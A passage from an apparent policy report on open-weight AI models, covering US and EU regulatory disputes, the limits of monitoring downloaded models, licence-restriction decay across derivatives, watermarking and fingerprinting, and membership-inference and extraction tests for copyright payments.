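The Open Source Initiative also says that research it has cited found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. This goes further than the Nvidia letter, whose signatories describe the risks of open weights as "real and distinct". Opponents of controls can accept that open models carry extra risk and still believe that restricting them would do more harm than good.

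### Competition and dependence

Open-weight models let a small company build a product without training its own model or paying a proprietary provider for every request. The company can store its data on its own computers, adapt the model to its needs and keep using the same version for years. The Open Source Initiative argues that restrictions would push startups towards a few proprietary services, whose owners could set the price.

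A levy and strict controls would both be easier to enforce in a market with fewer providers, because officials would have fewer companies to watch and bill. But those companies would have more power over prices, what people may generate, and any licensing deals with creators.

The signatories have their own commercial interests. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their services, and that many signatories want to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia benefits when more organisations run models, because it sells the chips. Commercial motives on each side are a reason to check both sides' factual claims carefully, but they don't show which side is right.

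Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It blames the tariffs for higher prices, less choice and less innovation in the United States. Chinese manufacturers meanwhile expanded rapidly in other countries. A ban on AI models could have similar effects on businesses that obey it. It would be harder to enforce against individuals, because they can download a model as a file, whereas an imported car has to pass through a port.

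### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Opponents can cite earlier court cases about encryption software. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a mathematician challenged export rules that required government permission to publish an encryption program online. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but the court later withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

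It isn't clear that this reasoning extends to model weights. A programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model that way, although researchers study them to understand how models behave. The government could argue that it was regulating what the file does, not any idea it expresses.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) supports that argument. The court accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech but still upheld an order barring a website from posting it, reasoning that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs. A narrow rule on weights that testers had found dangerous would have a better chance of surviving a similar challenge than a ban on publishing any weights without permission. The First Amendment would be a weaker obstacle to rules on how models are used, because it doesn't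 protect acts such as breaking into a bank.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

These arguments became urgent in Washington in July 2026, when a Chinese company released an unusually capable open-weight model. Until then, the government had mostly favoured openness. In a 2024 report, the Commerce Department found no need to restrict open models for the time being (Fortune, 2024). The Trump administration later called, in its AI plan, for developers to make such models freely available (The Jerusalem Post).

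Some officials still wanted to restrict Chinese models. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules aimed at them, but colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked the effort (Axios, *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, 2026). In June 2026 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. The administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026).

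On 16 July, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. According to Just Security, it scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable models. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, though the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models.

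The White House then accused Moonshot of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) notes that there was no evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful models. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that an official also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

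Senior officials spent weeks debating how to respond. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. Of these, the cloud ban would mainly affect businesses that rent computing power or buy access to hosted models.

Nvidia and its allies published their letter on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Only days earlier, OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 organisations, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

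Amodei published Anthropic's response on 27 July. The company agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, can strengthen competition and give customers more control. It also agrees that targeted measures are the right way to deal with distillation. But it rejects their claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers.

### What the government has done since

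The administration backed off after the industry protested. In August it told leading American AI companies that its new voluntary safety tests would not cover Chinese open-weight models (The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*). The government would test proprietary American models but not Chinese models that their developers cannot recall, which is the reverse of what supporters of tiered release want.

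*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List over the distillation allegations. A listing might not achieve much anyway, because the list mainly restricts what others may supply to a company, not what the company gives away. Zhipu was already on the list, yet anyone could still download the model that alarmed the House committee.

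In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres, which may delay future models. On 20 November the House committees published 12 recommendations. These include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and creating an American open-weight programme (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

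Many supporters and opponents of restrictions agree that American businesses use Chinese models because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. The committees' proposal for an American alternative reflects this view. In September, Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). A good domestic model could reduce dependence on China without a ban, but it would not reduce the risks of open weights, because users could remove its safeguards too.

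Industry groups are still campaigning against restrictions. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### What European law requires of open models

The European Union's AI Act already places binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers are exempt from some of these duties if they publish the model's weights, along with information about its architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

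| Duty under the AI Act | Proprietary model | Free and open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for following EU copyright law, including opt-outs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
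| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft | No | No | Yes |

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption because their licences are too restrictive. A licence that forbids commercial use, for example, disqualifies a model. Even exempt providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though the Act does not require them to pay creators.

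The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate for a language model is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Meta trained the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, almost four times the threshold.

Some newer models activate only part of the network for each token, which reduces the calculations needed. Beam, an open-weight model that the American startup Reflection AI released in October 2026, has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion for each token, according to Zhou. By the same estimate, its developer would have to train it on more than 70 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A capable model can therefore fall below the threshold, although the European Commission can designate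 one as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

Some of the extra duties are hard to fulfil after a developer publishes a model's weights. Protecting a model against theft does little good once anyone can download it, and a developer may never hear about a serious incident on someone else's computer. An accompanying voluntary code of practice acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release and clear warnings to later users.

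Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The Act does much less to restrict individuals. Under Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Pclanglais's Tintin adapter would be far below that threshold. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties under the Act.

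### The bills that go furthest

The United States has no comparable federal law, but some members of Congress want strict limits. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October 2026, would prohibit the federal government from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern". Zhou notes that the bill would also cover software built on those models, so an American company could lose government customers if its product used a Chinese model. The bill would allow limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

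A clause in the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would make the Department of Defense ban models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It would also cover derivative models, including those made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging a restricted model, or by training on its outputs. By mid-October, the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed the bill and the full House had passed its own version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

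Covering derivatives closes a loophole, since a supplier could otherwise fine-tune a Chinese model slightly and rename it. But officials would have to decide when a model is "substantially derived" from another, which could be difficult if the developer had merged several models or used only some outputs from a banned one. The government can require its suppliers to document what they use and can cancel their contracts if they lie, but it doesn't have this leverage over private users.

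The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It would also apply to proprietary systems, so it avoids the charge of singling out open models to protect their competitors.

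## Can anyone see what is done with a downloaded model?

A rule on how people use a model has little force if nobody can tell when they break it. A company that runs a proprietary model can check its own records, but regulators, developers and creators can't see what someone does with a downloaded model on a private laptop. They have to rely on what users make public.

### What a provider can see

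Besides refusing requests and banning accounts, the provider of a proprietary model can log what customers ask, scan the logs for signs of misuse, limit how many requests each account sends and check who its customers are.

Even so, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that providers have only a narrow view of what customers do with the answers. A provider may see a request for an invoice, but not the fraudulent email that delivers it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company also known as Zhipu.

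A developer loses even this view once it publishes the weights and, as Tse and colleagues point out, can no longer trace a case of misuse to its source. It can observe some use before publication by offering the model through its own servers. Z.AI gave vetted security partners early access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened it to more users, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Offering a model this way may reveal problems that laboratory tests missed, but anyone planning to misuse it has a reason to wait for the download.

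### What remains visible after a download

Outsiders can still learn something from four kinds of public evidence.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Which files people fetch, and how often | Whether anyone ran the file, and what they generated |
| Public derivative models | What people have adapted a model to do | Derivatives that their makers keep private |
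| Published outputs | What people generate and then circulate | Private outputs, and often which model produced the public ones |
| Incident reports | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | Harm that nobody noticed or connected to a model |

Download counts are a poor measure of use. An office may download a model once and let 5,000 employees use it, while an automated test may download the same file every night. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, counts more than 3 billion downloads from November 2023 to March 2026. It adds a separate source of usage data, because downloads alone do not show which models people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) draws on Hugging Face's internal records, which go back to June 2020. These records are more precise than the public counts because they exclude duplicates, but they also do not show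 what people do with a model after downloading it.

Derivative models can reveal more about what people want. The page for TintinIA, the adapter that draws Tintin, describes its purpose. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. However, counts of derivatives are incomplete. *The ATOM Report* leaves out those with five downloads or fewer and copies converted to run on personal computers. These exclusions make sense for measuring new development, but home users are especially likely to run the converted copies.

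Published material can expose serious misuse even when nobody has logged the prompts. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of proprietary services to infer how people misuse downloaded models. This can reveal types of misuse but may give a distorted picture, since people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to avoid a monitored service.

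### Use policies as a substitute for monitoring

A developer that cannot watch its users can still forbid certain uses, either in an acceptable use policy or in the licence, which sets the terms for using and sharing the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 85% named a licence, but only 21.2% had a use policy. Permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, covered 61.4% of the models.

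Suppose a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and later learns that a company is using it for mass surveillance. The licence gives everyone broad rights to use, change and share the model. It sets some conditions for sharing, but none restricts what the model is used for. The company has not broken the licence, so the licence gives the developer no grounds to object.

Publishing a separate policy may not help. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, mostly use Apache 2.0. Alibaba has a usage policy for them, but neither the model pages nor the licences mention it. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless users had proper notice of them.

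Some developers, including Meta, build a use policy into a custom licence. This gives them a stronger argument, but they still have to discover the breach. Copyright also may not protect model weights, because it generally requires a human author. If it does not, a licence that relies on copyright may give the developer little to enforce.

A permissive licence gives up only the developer's own right to object. Copyright and criminal law still apply, but the public loses a private enforcer that might have acted before the police or a rightholder did.

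Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 for AI models with a use policy attached. They accept that violations are hard to detect and that it is difficult to sue across borders. They would therefore ask people to acknowledge the rules when they download a model, encourage users to report violations, and have hosts restrict models that people repeatedly misuse.

### Do restrictions survive from one model to the next?

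A use policy also has to reach people who download a modified version of the model. Fine-tuning preserves much of what a model can do, but the person who uploads the modified version has to copy the licence to its page.

Xu, Ye and colleagues tested how often this happens in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026). In October 2025 they collected information on 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face. They identified 1,033,781 links between a model and another model it was derived from, including by fine-tuning, merging and compression.

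A program then searched the licences for restrictions on harmful uses, such as surveillance, malware and election interference. If a page named a standard licence without including its text, the program used the standard text. In a check on 200 licences, 96% of those it flagged contained such restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the licences that had them.

For each generation descended from a restricted original model, the researchers measured the share of models that still publicly showed a restriction. They fitted a curve to the results and found that this share halves every 1.31 generations.

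Imagine that one developer releases a model whose licence forbids surveillance. A second fine-tunes it for customer service, a third merges that version with another model, and a fourth compresses the result for laptops. If there were 1,000 chains like this, and they followed the fitted curve, the share after *h* steps would be 0.5^(*h*/1.31):

| Model in the chain | Steps from the original | Models still showing a restriction |
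|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned version | 1 | about 590 |
| Merged version | 2 | about 350 |
| Compressed version | 3 | about 200 |

Whether a model retains a restriction depends on that model's own licence evidence, so the fourth developer could restore a restriction that the third had left out. Retention does not show whether anyone obeyed the restriction.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could tell from public evidence if a restriction applied. A model failed if its own licence information was missing or unclear, if an ancestor's was missing, or if it merged models with conflicting terms that the evidence could not settle. They tested 133,812 descendants of 1,916 restricted originals. Of the models one step from the original, 38% passed. The share rose above half at some of the next three steps, but fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven.

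The paper defines the "governance horizon" as the point where no more than 20% of models pass, and places it at seven generations. Most models already fail at the first generation.

Makers of merged models were slightly more likely to drop a parent model's restrictions when another parent was unrestricted. They chose a permissive licence in 6.6% of those cases, compared with 4.5% when all the parents carried restrictions.

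For comparison, the researchers studied PyPI, a large collection of Python software whose packages list the other packages they need in machine-readable form. They scored licences from 0 for permissive to 1 for highly restrictive. Starting from packages that scored 1, the average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then mostly levelled off. Restrictions drop steeply at first in both systems, but only the model restrictions go on to nearly disappear. This suggests that machine-readable records help, although a package that relies on another package is different from a model made by altering another model.

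The team simulated three remedies for models with missing licence information. The first gave a model the strictest terms found among its ancestors. The second passed on terms only if all the ancestors' terms matched, and produced almost the same results. The third, mandatory licence declaration, did best. It required every affected model to have a definite status, and treated a model as restricted if none of its ancestors had known terms.

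| Share of affected models covered | Average horizon with strictest inherited terms | Average horizon with mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 generations | 7 generations |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Inheritance has little effect at first because many models belong to families in which nobody declared any terms. Mandatory declaration fills these gaps partly by assuming restrictions that some developers may never have intended. The results at 75% are also uncertain. Under mandatory declaration, the horizon ranged from 8 to more than 30 generations, depending on which models the simulation covered.

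The audit covers one host at one time, and a restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from a page. But a small company choosing a model is unlikely to check seven generations of licences, so a restriction that is missing from the page may have little effect in practice.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is a hidden pattern that helps people identify AI-generated content. One common method for text, which *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, works as follows:

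1. Before the model chooses each token, software uses the preceding tokens and a secret key to select part of the vocabulary. It calls these tokens green.
2. The software slightly raises the chance that the model will choose a green token.
3. Someone with the key later reconstructs the green lists and counts how many green tokens the text contains.

The count can support a statistical test. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) starts from the assumption that the text is natural, then asks how likely it would be to contain so many green tokens by chance. If *g* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the total number of tokens and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary marked green, the test score is:

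*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*)

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step. A natural text would contain about 50 green tokens. If the text has 80, the score is (80 − 50) / √37.5, or about 4.9. The chance of finding at least 80 in a natural text is roughly two in a million.

This method suits proprietary services because the provider controls the software that chooses the tokens. With a downloaded model, the user controls that software. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether watermarks built into the weights by developers lasted after common changes such as fine-tuning, merging and compression. No existing method was truly durable.

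### How well watermarks last

Later methods have improved on this. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters the model's final layer so that its ordinary output contains the pattern. *MarkTune* (2025) tests another watermark in the weights. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when users fine-tune and combine watermarked models. The table shows how much watermarked text the detectors found when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text.

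| Watermark | Detection before changes | Change to the model | Detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | Nearly 100% | Compression | 100% |
| OpenStamp | Nearly 100% | Fine-tuning to follow instructions | 100% for news-style text, 70% for answers to instructions |
| MarkTune | 96% | Compression | 75% |
| MarkTune | 96% | Pruning, which removes some weights | 84% |
| MarkTune | 96% | Merging | 58% |
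| Watermarks tested by Scharff and colleagues | About 98% | Fine-tuning for a particular field | 15–25% in that field, 28–40% elsewhere |

The teams used different models and texts, so the figures cannot be used to rank the methods. But they show that results depend heavily on how people change a model after downloading it. Many of these changes are routine, and the users who make them may not be trying to hide anything. More than 40,000 merged models are publicly available on Hugging Face, according to Scharff and colleagues. They raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points for one common merging method by simulating merges while training the watermark.

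Developers also have to add the watermark before they release a model's weights. OpenStamp's detector compares how likely a text is under the watermarked model and under the original, so the developer has to keep the original weights secret. It cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public. Bakshi and colleagues also acknowledge that their score is not a formal statistical test, so unlike the count of green tokens, it would not give a court a precise chance of error.

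If a social network scanned a million human-written posts with a 1% false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 10,000, so a match would be a reason to investigate but not enough evidence to punish someone. Even a correct match identifies only the model, not the user, and someone must first obtain the text to check it.

### Fingerprints in weights

Fingerprints identify a model itself, which could help show that a company had ignored a model's licence or that a government supplier had renamed a banned model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) explains that developers add watermarks before release, whereas fingerprints usually rely on features a model already has. A good fingerprint stays similar when someone modifies the model but differs clearly from the fingerprints of unrelated models.

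Some methods compare the weights directly, so investigators need the model file. *SELF* (2025) reports that a Llama 2 model's fingerprint stayed close to the original even after fine-tuning so extensive that the model performed much worse. But *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* warns that extensive further training, or removing whole blocks of weights, can substantially change the features these methods rely on.

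Other methods compare what models produce, which can work even if investigators have access only to a running service. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports on a fingerprint that developers add deliberately. The test for it identified fingerprinted models in all 57 trials, and the fingerprint could also carry over to a new model trained on the original's outputs. None of three models without the fingerprint triggered a false alarm, but three is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A test that wrongly flagged a third of ordinary models would still clear all three about 30% of the time.

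*Stemma* (2026) makes a larger comparison, using seven groups of eight models, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. Three of the groups contain Qwen models with similar designs but different origins, which makes it harder to tell related models from lookalikes.

Checking all of Hugging Face would be much harder. Casper and colleagues note that comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping the whole site with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Existing methods also work less well on models with several parents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these tools to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, because they are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. The institute thinks the main obstacle is building them into the sites that distribute models.

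Developers may not be using watermarks, fingerprints or similar techniques much yet. Casper and colleagues found no mention of them in the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language models and several image and video models, although some developers may use them without saying so. An investigator could test a company's public chatbot, but to test a model on someone's laptop, they would first need to find it and gain access to it.

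### When partial evidence is enough

Many rules can work without complete monitoring because the harm is visible, as with unauthorised Tintin posters or fake nude pictures that a student circulates. Rules on publishing derivative models can work because the upload is public. Testing whether a particular work was in the training data does not require a record of how people use the model.

A levy on commercial revenue doesn't require such records either, because officials can calculate it from company accounts. To divide the money according to use, a collecting society could ask a sample of people to record what they generate. If 10% of a random sample of 1,000 users made comics, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, which may be good enough to divide a fund between illustrators and other broad groups. A sample of that size would not show how much to pay an artist whose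 style only one user in 100,000 imitates. A fee for each picture would require a record of every picture, which people who run models locally have little reason to provide.

Partial evidence is much less useful for enforcing a ban on private use. To find out whether someone generates pictures of Tintin at home, authorities would have to search their computer or require software that reports how they use it. Either would be a severe intrusion for such a minor offence.

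Sampling users is also inadequate for preventing rare but catastrophic misuse. If one user in 100,000 were trying to make a biological weapon, a random sample of 1,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including such a person, and that person would be unlikely to report the attempt honestly. Besides testing models before release, authorities could act at another step in the attack. For example, Tse and colleagues suggest requiring DNA suppliers to check the sequences customers order.

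## Can payment be tied to particular works and to models given away for free?

A scheme that pays for particular works has to establish whether a developer trained on a work, how much the work contributed to the model, and who owes the money. Open weights can make it easier to investigate training and contribution, because anyone can test them without the developer's permission. Deciding who owes the money is harder when people download the model for free, because the downloads bring in no revenue to share.

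### Testing whether a developer used a work

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A model gets better at predicting the texts it is trained on, so a tester feeds it a passage and records the probability it gives each successive token. Unusually high probabilities suggest the passage was in the training data. But a model also gives high probabilities to clichés and standard legal phrases, so the tester has to distinguish these from passages the model learned.

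Researchers usually judge such tests by a score called AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen text from the training data above a randomly chosen text from outside it. A perfect test scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Some early tests scored well because the comparison was unfair. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from 2023 onwards as texts outside the training set. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that a simple program could separate the two groups by their vocabulary, without using any language model. It caught 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones.

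To make a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues used partly trained Pythia models, whose training data and order are public. They compared texts the models had already trained on with texts that came later in the same shuffled data. On five models with up to 2.8 billion weights, six published tests for telling the two groups apart had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than chance.

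Tests that use more computation do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. To test one model, they compared it with 128 others, some trained on the text in question and some not. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for their largest model, which had about a billion weights. When they halved one small model's training data and ran through it twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. No illustrator or novelist could afford to run this test on a commercial model, because it would mean training 128 versions of that model.

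The most promising recent results come from testing long documents and whole collections. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) combined evidence from eight long passages in each scientific paper and achieved an AUC of about 0.76 on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. When set to wrongly flag 1% of papers not used in training, the test caught 15.6% of those that were.

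These error rates would cause trouble in a payment scheme. Suppose authors register a million papers and a developer has trained on 100,000 of them. The test would correctly flag 15,600 of those papers and wrongly flag 9,000 of the other 900,000. More than a third of the payments would go to the wrong papers, and 84,400 papers the developer used would earn nothing.

The test worked much better on collections than on individual papers. When half the papers in a collection were in the training data, Niu and colleagues detected a difference from unused papers in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. But when they tried to list the individual papers used, keeping false entries below 10% on average, they found only about 11–13% of them, even in collections where the model had trained on every paper. A publisher might therefore be able to show that a developer had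 used its journal, but not which articles. That could support a claim for a collective fee, but not a royalty for each author.

Fine-tuning leaves stronger traces. When a Llama model was fine-tuned on medical questions and answers, the method distinguished the training examples from others with an AUC of 0.97. It might also work for small adapters, though Niu and colleagues tested only text. The method requires documents that the developer definitely used and others that it definitely did not. The unused ones have to resemble the works under test, because differences in subject or date can otherwise look like evidence of training.

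A developer can also make detection harder by rewriting texts before training on them. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on paraphrases that kept the meaning of the originals. Membership tests performed much worse on these models, and they concluded that such tests are not enough on their own to settle a copyright dispute. They note that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model.

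Creators could prepare for a dispute by planting distinctive markers in their work before publishing it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes markers that would make a model respond in a recognisable way if it had trained on the document. Markers can't help with works that developers have already copied.

### What extraction can prove

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. It is stronger evidence than a membership score because the output contains the passage itself, and a long enough match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A model that assigned each of those tokens a 90% chance would still produce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts.

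In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%.

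Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some famous titles, including *1984*. When the researchers gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated nearly the whole book. But they could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Both novels were in Books3, which Meta had used to train Llama.

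A scheme that paid only for extractable works would therefore pay J. K. Rowling but not Kadrey, even though the developer copied books by both. It would favour bestsellers, because people quote and repost them so often that the same passages appear many times in a model's training data. The researchers also argue that memorisation varies too much between books for authors to bring claims about it as a single class.

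Extraction can also overstate what a model has memorised. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2, a model with public training data, to continue passages from Wikipedia. It reproduced ten-token continuations that were not in its training data about 24% as often as those that were. They recommend comparing suspected training passages with similar passages that the model can't have trained on. Passing this comparison is evidence that the model trained on a passage, but a passage that fails may still have been in the training data.

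This distinction already matters in litigation. Cooper reports that current and prospective plaintiffs have asked about the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which claims that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. That figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the text. Cooper accepts that the paper found some genuine extracts hundreds of words long, but considers the 85–90% figure invalid.

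### Disclosure and a presumption of use

The law could make much of this detective work unnecessary by requiring developers to disclose what they used. The European Copyright Society (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act already requires a public summary. The summary doesn't have to list every work, but naming one dataset can settle thousands of cases, because authors who know that a developer used Books3 can check whether their own books are in it. A description such as "publicly available websites" would be of very little use to them.

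*Creative Sovereignty as National Security*, a 2026 proposal for the United Kingdom, would make auditable transparency and compulsory payment conditions of access to the market. This could put pressure on a company with British customers, but it would matter less to someone who posts weights under a pseudonym and sells nothing.

A presumption of use would go further by reversing the burden of proof. A creator would only have to show that use was likely, for instance because a developer's software had visited the website where the work appeared. The developer would then have to prove that it had not trained on the work. India's committee similarly places the main burden of proving compliance on developers.

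Such a presumption would give developers a reason to keep good records, but its effect depends on how much evidence a creator needs to invoke it. If a creator only had to show that a picture was online before training began, nearly every picture on the web would qualify, and the presumption would do little to separate used works from unused ones.

The presumption also works badly for derivative models. Pclanglais, who made the Tintin adapter, could probably say which 125 panels it was trained on, but has no way to prove what Stability AI used to train SDXL. If the presumption covered everyone who published a derivative model, hobbyists would have to answer for data they had never seen. Applying it only to the original developer would avoid this, but creators would get nothing if that developer was anonymous or beyond the reach of the courts.

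### Calculating a work's share

Even a complete list of training data would not show how much each work contributed. The best-known way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. According to *Market Design for AI* (2026), two research teams adapted it to training data in 2019.

The idea is to add works to the training data one at a time and measure how much each improves the model. Because the improvement depends on which works are already there, the calculation averages over every possible order. For work *i* in a set *N* of *n* works, the formula is:

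*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here, *S* is a group of works that does not include *i*, |*S*| is the number of works in it, and *v*(*S*) is the quality of a model trained on it. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the works in which exactly the works in *S* come before *i*, and the second is the improvement in quality from adding *i* to *S*.

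Suppose a tiny image model trains on two similar photographs of a bridge, A and B, and one photograph of a horse, C. A model with no training data scores zero on a quality test. The other scores are:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 60 |
| B | 60 |
| C | 30 |
| A and B | 70 |
| A and C | 90 |
| B and C | 90 |
| A, B and C | 100 |

There are six possible orders:

| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
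|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 30 |

The three shares add up to 100, so a fund of €100 would pay €35 to each bridge photographer and €30 to the photographer of the horse. A simpler method would remove the photographs from the full set one at a time and measure each loss. A and B would then get only 10 points each, because each bridge picture can replace the other, even though the model scores only 30 without either of them.

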